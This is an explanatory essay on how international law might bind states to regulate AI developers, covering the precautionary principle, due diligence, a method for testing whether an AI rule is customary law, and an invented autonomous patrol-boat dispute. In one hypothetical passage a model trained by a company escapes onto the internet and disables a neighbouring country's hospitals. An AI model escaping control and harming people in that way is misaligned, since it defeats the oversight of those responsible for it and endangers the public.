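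Druzin and colleagues start from the disagreement among experts about whether AI threatens humanity at all, which is the kind of uncertainty the precautionary principle addresses. They argue that the principle has spread beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety, and European court rulings on medicines. They also argue that it requires states to act rather than merely permitting them to. Finally, they use human rights law to make the duty enforceable. Every state must protect the right to life, and human rights bodies have read this as a duty to guard against threats that have not yet killed anyone. Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI developers, but they leave open what the regulations should say.

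Human rights law has the advantage that courts and committees already hear complaints under it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to license and supervise dangerous activities. One of its leading cases concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish dump in Istanbul.

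These precedents give Druzin and colleagues less support than they need. In the Istanbul case, an expert report had warned the authorities about methane, so the danger was known and specific. The article also cites the committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the committee considered threats from rising seas ten to fifteen years away. It rejected the islanders' right-to-life claim, partly because that period left time to protect them, although it found violations of other rights.

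The treaty also works poorly against the two countries that matter most. China has signed it but not ratified it, and the United States has long maintained that it protects only people on American territory. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also part of customary international law, and they cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that a state can be responsible for environmental damage to people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. The territorial limit matters less for extinction than for other risks, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill the state's own residents too, so an American could rely on the United States' duty to Americans.

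### Whether precaution is custom

Judges have avoided saying that the precautionary principle is a rule of customary law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one. Five years later, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" toward making it one. Druzin and colleagues cite both rulings and describe precaution as a general principle of law, which is a separate source of international law from custom. But much of their evidence comes from environmental treaties and practice, and a World Trade Organization appeal body doubted in 1998 that the principle had a settled meaning outside environmental law.

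Whether precaution is itself custom matters less after the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion. The court said that the precautionary approach, "where applicable", guides states in deciding what their duty to prevent harm requires, though it did not declare precaution to be custom. A state that ignored "plausible indications of potential risks" would fail to exercise due diligence. If the duty to prevent harm covers AI, precaution probably applies too, and nobody has to prove that it is a separate rule. Otherwise, precaution has little legal basis outside human rights law.

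Even a binding precautionary principle would not put the whole burden of proof on developers. Druzin and colleagues think companies should have to show that a model is safe before selling it, but they acknowledge that this reading of the principle lacks enough international support. In the pulp mills case, the Court said that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof.

### Harm outside the environment

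The climate opinion deals with "the environment", and most conceivable AI disasters would not be environmental. The environmental duty might cover an AI system that helped someone release an engineered virus, since the virus would spread through air, water or animals. It would not cover an AI system that shut down a neighboring country's hospitals unless "the environment" were read much more loosely.

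There are good arguments that the duty extends beyond environmental harm. The Corfu Channel case was about mines and warships, and the Court still cites it as a source of the environmental rule. The Trail arbitrators spoke of injury to property and people. In 2001 the International Law Commission proposed articles on preventing cross-border harm to people, property and the environment, but only harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". A power station fire caused by a cyberattack would probably meet that condition, but the mass spread of false news stories would not.

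The best test of the wider duty so far is cyberspace, where governments have had to say whether they must stop hackers on their territory from attacking other countries. In legal views sent to a UN expert group in 2021, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands said that due diligence applied. The United States said it had not found the practice and opinio juris to support a general obligation, and Britain doubted that there was enough practice for a specific rule on cyberspace. The American and British doubts count heavily against applying the duty to AI, because a runaway AI system would do much of its damage through computer networks. Both countries have major AI laboratories on their territory, and the rule they doubted is the closest existing one.

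A lawyer could answer that the Corfu Channel duty is general, so a government that wants an exception for computers should have to prove one. Judge Shahabuddeen reasoned similarly when he argued that nuclear powers needed a rule permitting their weapons. Most of the judges were not persuaded, but the Court itself has stated the general duty at issue here. However, the duty applies only when a state *knowingly* allows harmful acts. A government that does not know what a laboratory's model can do may escape responsibility under this duty, but not under the environmental duty, which requires it to find out.

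### How much risk is enough

Druzin and colleagues write that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is more than zero, but the same is true of almost any new technology, so a risk above zero cannot be the threshold. According to the climate opinion, the duty arises when there is a risk of *significant* harm, and judges must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If a dam above a foreign town has a one in a thousand chance of failing each year, and its failure would kill 50,000 people, the average is 50 deaths a year, and the government must take the danger seriously even though the dam will probably stand for centuries. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also expressly cover a low probability of disastrous harm.

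Nobody can calculate such a figure for AI, and critics of regulation rely on this. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential danger is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. This is a reasonable argument against a costly ban but a weaker one against testing and incident reports, which cost much less and would produce the missing knowledge. The Rio wording fits this distinction, since it covers only "cost-effective" measures.

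Governments can also no longer easily deny that there are plausible signs of danger. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* reports that the General Assembly decided in 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI. In June 2026 the panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether the system acts by itself or somebody misuses it, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. China's delegate at the 2023 summit called AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". These statements and the incidents during tests in 2026 probably meet the standard of plausible indications. They do not justify the stringent standard that the Court set for climate change, which depended on scientific findings that no participant could seriously dispute.

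### From states to laboratories

International law imposes almost none of these duties on companies directly. Human rights treaties bind states, and the UN's principles on business and human rights are voluntary. A laboratory's conduct does not count as the state's merely because the laboratory is on its territory. But Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies with due diligence. The Trail smelter, for instance, belonged to a company. The International Court of Justice said that states must regulate private as well as public operators, with effective monitoring and enforcement.

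Suppose a company in one country trains a model that escapes onto the internet and disables hospitals in another. The injured state would have no claim against the company under general international law. To hold the company's government responsible, it would have to show that the government knew or should have known of the danger, had means of reducing it, and did not make reasonable use of them. A government that had required tests, inspected the laboratory and acted on earlier incidents would have a good defense, even if people died.

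If a court did apply the duty to AI, it could use many of the non-binding texts that fail as evidence of a new custom, because courts assess due diligence partly against current standards, whether binding or not. The climate opinion suggests some counterparts for AI.

| Part of due diligence in the climate opinion | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Best available science | Reports of the UN scientific panel on AI |
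| Laws that bind private operators, with enforcement | Compulsory testing of models, which Schwab and colleagues found only in the EU |
| Current standards, including non-binding ones | Summit declarations and the Paris Call's promises on testing |
| Assessing risks and notifying other states | Tests before release and alerts about serious incidents |
| More effort from more capable states | The heaviest duties on the United States and China |

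A government might therefore have to explain why it does not require outside tests that its own companies have publicly promised to allow. Today's declarations could realistically gain some legal effect this way, but six countries and ten companies hardly set a world standard, and a government that rejected the text could say so. Judges in climate cases could also measure states' efforts against the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, a 2015 treaty, but governments have agreed on no comparable measure for AI.

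Enforcement would be difficult as well. Each state owes its climate duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, so a state can object to a breach that has not injured it. The same should hold for an AI danger that threatens everyone. But the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on nuclear weapons and the climate.

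An opinion that followed the climate case would oblige governments to supervise their laboratories, but it would probably not prohibit any kind of AI. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that companies must be held accountable too, and compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States allow all three under strict supervision. A government that licensed and tested its laboratories as strictly could meet a duty of due diligence and still let them try to build superintelligence.

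## How to test whether a proposed AI rule has become law

Anyone who claims that customary law now contains a specific rule about AI has to prove that the rule exists, unlike a lawyer who relies on the old duty to prevent harm. A reader can check such a claim with the steps below, which follow the International Law Commission's conclusions.

### Write the rule and list who could break it

The first step is to state the proposed rule in one sentence that describes something a state could visibly do wrong. "States must keep AI under human control" is too vague, because two governments can accept it and still disagree about which systems comply. "No state may fire an autonomous weapon at a person unless someone has approved that target" is specific enough to test.

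Vague wording can hide disagreement among governments about what an AI rule requires. In 1951 Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that a country could claim a bay as its own waters only if the line across it was ten miles or shorter. Some states used that limit and others used a different one, so the judges held that the ten-mile rule was not general law. Similarly, if governments support different versions of an AI rule, that is evidence against each version being law, and only the part they share could be custom.

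The next step is to list the states that could break the rule and the date when each became able to. The list should include states that could buy the system as well as those that could build it. A state's restraint counts only from that date, because before then it had nothing to give up. General restraint from publishing fake videos of foreign leaders would be evidence of a rule, because every government could publish one. Very few countries could train one of the most capable AI models, so the fact that the others haven't is not evidence. The case for the rule is weaker if most states on the list do what it forbids, or if nearly all the states said to follow it are not on the list. A ban can also look universal until the system becomes cheap enough for more states to break it.

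### Collect what each state does and says

For each state on the list, record what its government, legislature, courts and armed forces have done and said, then judge the record as a whole. When Germany sued Italy for allowing victims of Nazi crimes to sue it in Italian courts, Italy relied on a Greek supreme court judgment that had denied Germany immunity. But the Greek government had refused to enforce that judgment, a special Greek court had taken the opposite view, and the supreme court had later changed its own position. The International Court of Justice concluded in 2012 that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument. An AI law that nobody enforces is similarly weak evidence that a state accepts the rule. Offhand remarks and statements by junior officials carry less weight. Contradictions in the records of the states most involved count against the rule.

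Evidence of much state conduct will be missing because governments seldom reveal how they use AI in intelligence or targeting. *The Decline of International Humanitarian Law Opinio Juris* (Schmitt and Watts, 2015) points out that cyber operations are also usually classified, so there is often no visible practice from which to infer legal belief. Researchers should record such conduct as unknown rather than as compliance. The more unknowns there are among the states most able to break the rule, the weaker any finding will be.

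Leaks can help show what a state did, but leaked legal advice is weaker evidence of what the state believes. The fullest American analysis of drone strikes that Schmitt and Watts could find was an unsigned, undated draft leaked to the press in 2013, and a government may never have adopted such a draft as its position.

### Decide whether older precedents fit

Supporters of an AI rule will often cite conduct from before AI. Lawyers have debated this method mainly in relation to cyberspace, because most customary rules are older than the internet.

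Some lawyers interpret a customary rule by its purpose, as they would a treaty. For example, custom requires a state to protect foreign investors' property from physical violence. Since much property now consists of data, these lawyers would extend the duty to attacks by hackers. Their opponents reply that custom has no text to interpret. Its content is whatever states did and accepted as law, so a lawyer has to check whether the new case is similar enough to that conduct.

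The Court has often required past examples to closely match the case before it. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, its predecessor looked for "precedents offering a close analogy" and set aside incidents that involved only one ship. In the North Sea case, the Court disregarded boundaries between countries that face each other across the water, because Germany and its neighbors lie side by side.

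A close comparison can show that only part of an old rule fits a new technology. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations sponsored by a NATO-accredited center, reports that most of its experts thought it reasonable to apply the law of blockade to cutting an enemy's internet connections. But a navy can capture a ship that breaks a blockade, which nobody can do with a packet of data. Neutral ships also have to change course, while internet traffic usually finds another route without the user noticing. The duty to notify other states of a blockade is easier to carry over, since a state can send the notice by email instead of telegram.

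The 2025 climate opinion extended an older rule further, applying a duty with roots in a dispute over smelter fumes to global climate change. The difference probably lies in how broadly states had accepted each rule. They had accepted the duty to prevent environmental harm in general terms, but the rules on blockade came from the practice of stopping ships and aircraft. It therefore helps to record the exact words governments used to accept the older rule. In 1964 Czechoslovakia said that the ban on intervention covered "any external pressure" on a country's free choice of political system, which is broad enough to include an AI-run disinformation campaign. The claim that an older rule covers an AI system is weaker if the system differs in a way that mattered to the old practice, or if governments deny that the rule extends to it.

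### Separate legal claims from moral and policy ones

A researcher should classify each statement as legal, moral or policy. "Unlawful" and "obliged" usually signal a legal claim, "abhorrent" a moral one, and "committed to" a policy. But officials mix the three, and even their legal arguments can be unclear. When Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended American drone strikes in a 2010 speech, Schmitt and Watts could not tell whether he was relying on self-defense, on the existence of an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, or on both. A statement that remains ambiguous when read in full should not count as a legal claim.

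An isolated phrase in a government's statements is weak evidence that it accepts an AI rule as law. In a 1952 case about American citizens in Morocco, the International Court of Justice found phrases in diplomatic letters that could be read as French acknowledgments of American rights. It gave them little weight because the correspondence as a whole showed that both governments were looking for a compromise without conceding anything.

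It also helps to ask who benefits from a state's legal claim. Schmitt (2020) argued in *Taming the Lawless Void* that states reject the idea of a lawless cyberspace but favor readings of the law that deter attackers and leave themselves free to respond. Self-serving legal claims still count, but a claim that disadvantages the state making it is better evidence. Conduct that a treaty requires belongs in a separate category, unless the state also follows the treaty's rule toward countries that have not joined. If most of the states able to break the proposed rule explain their restraint as policy rather than legal duty, that counts heavily against its being law.

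### Interpret silence

Most governments will have said nothing about a proposed rule. Schmitt and Watts found that states had largely stopped explaining their views on the law of war. The United States had never fully set out which parts of Additional Protocol I it regarded as custom, though 174 states had joined the treaty. Courts, scholars and humanitarian groups offered their own views instead, and Schmitt and Watts warned that this speculation could become law over time. Both taught at American military institutions and wanted states to regain control of the law, which others might not welcome. But their observation still matters when testing a rule, because much of the available commentary comes from people who cannot create custom.

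Governments have since said more about international law in cyberspace. In January 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council adopted a common position, according to Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*. The African Union (2024) also encouraged its members to issue individual statements, which would be better evidence of each state's view. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions before the last session of a UN working group on the subject (CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*). In a United Nations transcript of later talks, a speaker said that international law clearly applies and that the task is to understand "how exactly". Broad agreement of this kind would not prove that a specific rule on AI has become law.

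A state's silence is stronger evidence of its legal views when the conduct affected it. If a foreign AI system disables a country's hospitals and the country's government says nothing, it has probably chosen not to complain, provided it knew who was responsible and was able to respond. Its silence is then evidence that it did not consider the conduct unlawful. Silence from a country the attack did not affect shows very little.

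### Date the objections and examine the excuses

The test should include the date, wording and audience of every objection, because an internal memorandum does not make a state a persistent objector. Objections from several of the states most involved are evidence against the existence of the rule itself.

In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that conduct contrary to a rule should generally count as a breach, not as the start of a new rule. A government that denies breaking a rule or claims an exception therefore gives evidence for the rule, while one that openly claims a right to repeat the conduct gives evidence against it.

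When an AI system appears to break the proposed rule, the government responsible can nearly always say that the system malfunctioned. It may be conceding that a deliberate act would have been illegal, or it may only be apologizing. The statement is better evidence for the rule if the government also accepts legal responsibility and pays compensation. A protest is weak evidence if the victim state calls the conduct dangerous or unfriendly but not unlawful. If victims regularly avoid calling such conduct unlawful, that counts against the rule.

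### Reach a finding

The finding depends mainly on the states that could break the rule.

| What these states do and say | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nearly all keep the rule, most say the law requires it, and few object | Probably custom |
| Most keep it, but their reasons are mixed | Possibly forming |
| Most keep it and call it policy | Not custom, despite the restraint |
| Many openly break it and claim a right to | Not custom |

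A researcher should state their confidence separately from the finding and say which new fact would change the finding. Confidence should be low if the most important conduct is secret, even if all the visible evidence points the same way. Court judgments are a useful check, but the International Law Commission bases their weight partly on how thoroughly the judges examined the evidence and how states received the result. It also warns that the law may have changed since the judgment.

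### What chatbots did with the same task

Few people have time to check nearly two hundred governments. In 2025 two American law professors, Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, tested whether chatbots could help. They asked ChatGPT and Meta AI whether particular norms were customary international law, and pressed them for evidence from individual countries and for any persistent objectors. They compared the answers with their own knowledge but did not score them. The questioning took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages.

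ChatGPT and Meta AI both answered the easy questions correctly, treating the ban on torture as customary law and finding no customary ban on the death penalty. ChatGPT also correctly declined to classify states that still execute people as persistent objectors, because practice is too divided for a ban to exist. On a harder question, about states that join treaties with invalid reservations, Meta AI labeled the United States a persistent objector to one approach, while ChatGPT found practice too varied to identify a fixed rule.

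Most errors appeared when the professors asked for proof. ChatGPT had listed Australia among the states that objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, but could not produce the objection. It also named ten countries in the Global South that supposedly accepted the rule on when a state is responsible for armed groups it controls, but its only source was a report about violence against gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. Meta AI cited a death penalty ruling that the International Court of Justice had never made. Although the law sets no required number of states, ChatGPT suggested that a ban on the death penalty might need 75 to 80 percent of them, and Meta AI offered ranges of 100 to 120 states and 50 to 70.

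A false objection like Australia's could change a finding. Today's models are much more capable than those of early 2025 and can look up documents, so invented rulings are less of a worry. But a better model could still give too much weight to the most plentiful text. Deeks and Hollis suspected, without data to prove it, that chatbots reflect the many human rights publications by scholars and campaigners more than the smaller number of government statements.

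Relying on chatbots to identify custom can make the evidence circular. Suppose a chatbot reports that a rule on AI is customary law because many campaigners say so, lawyers repeat the answer, and later models are trained on what the lawyers wrote. The claim then appears to have more support, although no state has done or said anything new. Governments could also publish large amounts of text to influence the answers. Chatbots are still useful for finding documents, as long as someone opens each one and checks that it expresses a state's own position.

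### An invented dispute over a patrol boat

The following dispute, including its states and numbers, is invented. Tesmark has armed patrol boats that can fire without a person deciding to. In 2031 one of them orders a fishing boat from neighboring Maravia to stop, fires warning shots and then disables its engine. Nobody is hurt. Maravia accepts that a human officer could lawfully have fired the same shots. But it argues that customary international law forbids a state from letting a machine fire on a civilian vessel unless a person has decided to fire.

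There are 190 states, and 40 of them, including Tesmark, have such boats.

| | Say a person should decide | Silent | Object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States with such boats | 28 | 9 | 3 | 40 |
| States without them | 70 | 78 | 2 | 150 |
| All states | 98 | 87 | 5 | 190 |

Maravia points out that 98 states support the rule and only five object. Its best evidence is that 37 of the 40 states with these boats, including the nine silent ones, leave every decision to fire to an officer. It adds that Tesmark cannot be a persistent objector because the government told no other state of its objection until after the shooting. Tesmark's defense ministry had rejected the rule in 2028, but only in an internal memorandum.

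Tesmark replies that 70 of Maravia's supporters have given up nothing, because they have no such boats. It adds that the silence of the other 78 states without them doesn't show acceptance, since no machine had ever fired on their vessels. Tesmark then cites the published coast guard instructions of the 28 supporters that do have the boats. Five of these states say that international law requires an officer to decide, while 23 describe the requirement as national policy, which a minister may change.

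Tesmark should win because those instructions show that few of the states that could break the rule treat it as law, even though the practice is widespread and consistent. If 23 sets of instructions had cited international law and five had cited policy, Maravia would probably win on the same conduct, and Tesmark's late objection would not exempt it. We can be fairly confident in this finding because the instructions are public and the boats operate where other states can see them.

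### Who could rule

The International Court of Justice could decide Maravia's dispute with Tesmark only if both countries consented. They could consent through an agreement about that dispute, a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or general declarations accepting its jurisdiction. Maravia would also have to show that the dispute existed before it sued. The Marshall Islands failed to show this in its case against Pakistan, so Maravia should send Tesmark a clear legal protest first. A judgment would bind only the two countries, though lawyers elsewhere would cite it.

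Only UN bodies can request an advisory opinion, but they do not need the consent of the states whose conduct is in question. The General Assembly and the Security Council can ask about any legal question. Other UN organs and agencies need the Assembly's authorization and can ask only about their own work. The World Health Organization's request on nuclear weapons failed because the question fell outside its work. Governments that wanted an opinion on AI would need a majority in the Assembly, where 78 votes were enough for the nuclear request in 1994.

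The General Assembly would have to word its question to the International Court of Justice carefully. The court took about nineteen months to give its opinion on nuclear weapons and about twenty-eight to give its opinion on climate change, and an AI system can change a great deal in that time. A question about letting any machine decide to fire would stay relevant longer than one about a particular kind of autonomous boat. Asking too early is also risky. If the court found that no rule existed, governments could cite that opinion for years, even after their practice had begun to change.

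National courts can rule on custom too, as the US Supreme Court did in the fishing-boat case. The International Law Commission advises caution in relying on their judgments, because national judges may lack expertise in international law and may not have heard other governments' arguments. But a national judgment counts as practice by the court's own state. If a court in Tesmark held that international law required an officer to decide, that would be better evidence for Maravia than another speech by a state without such boats.
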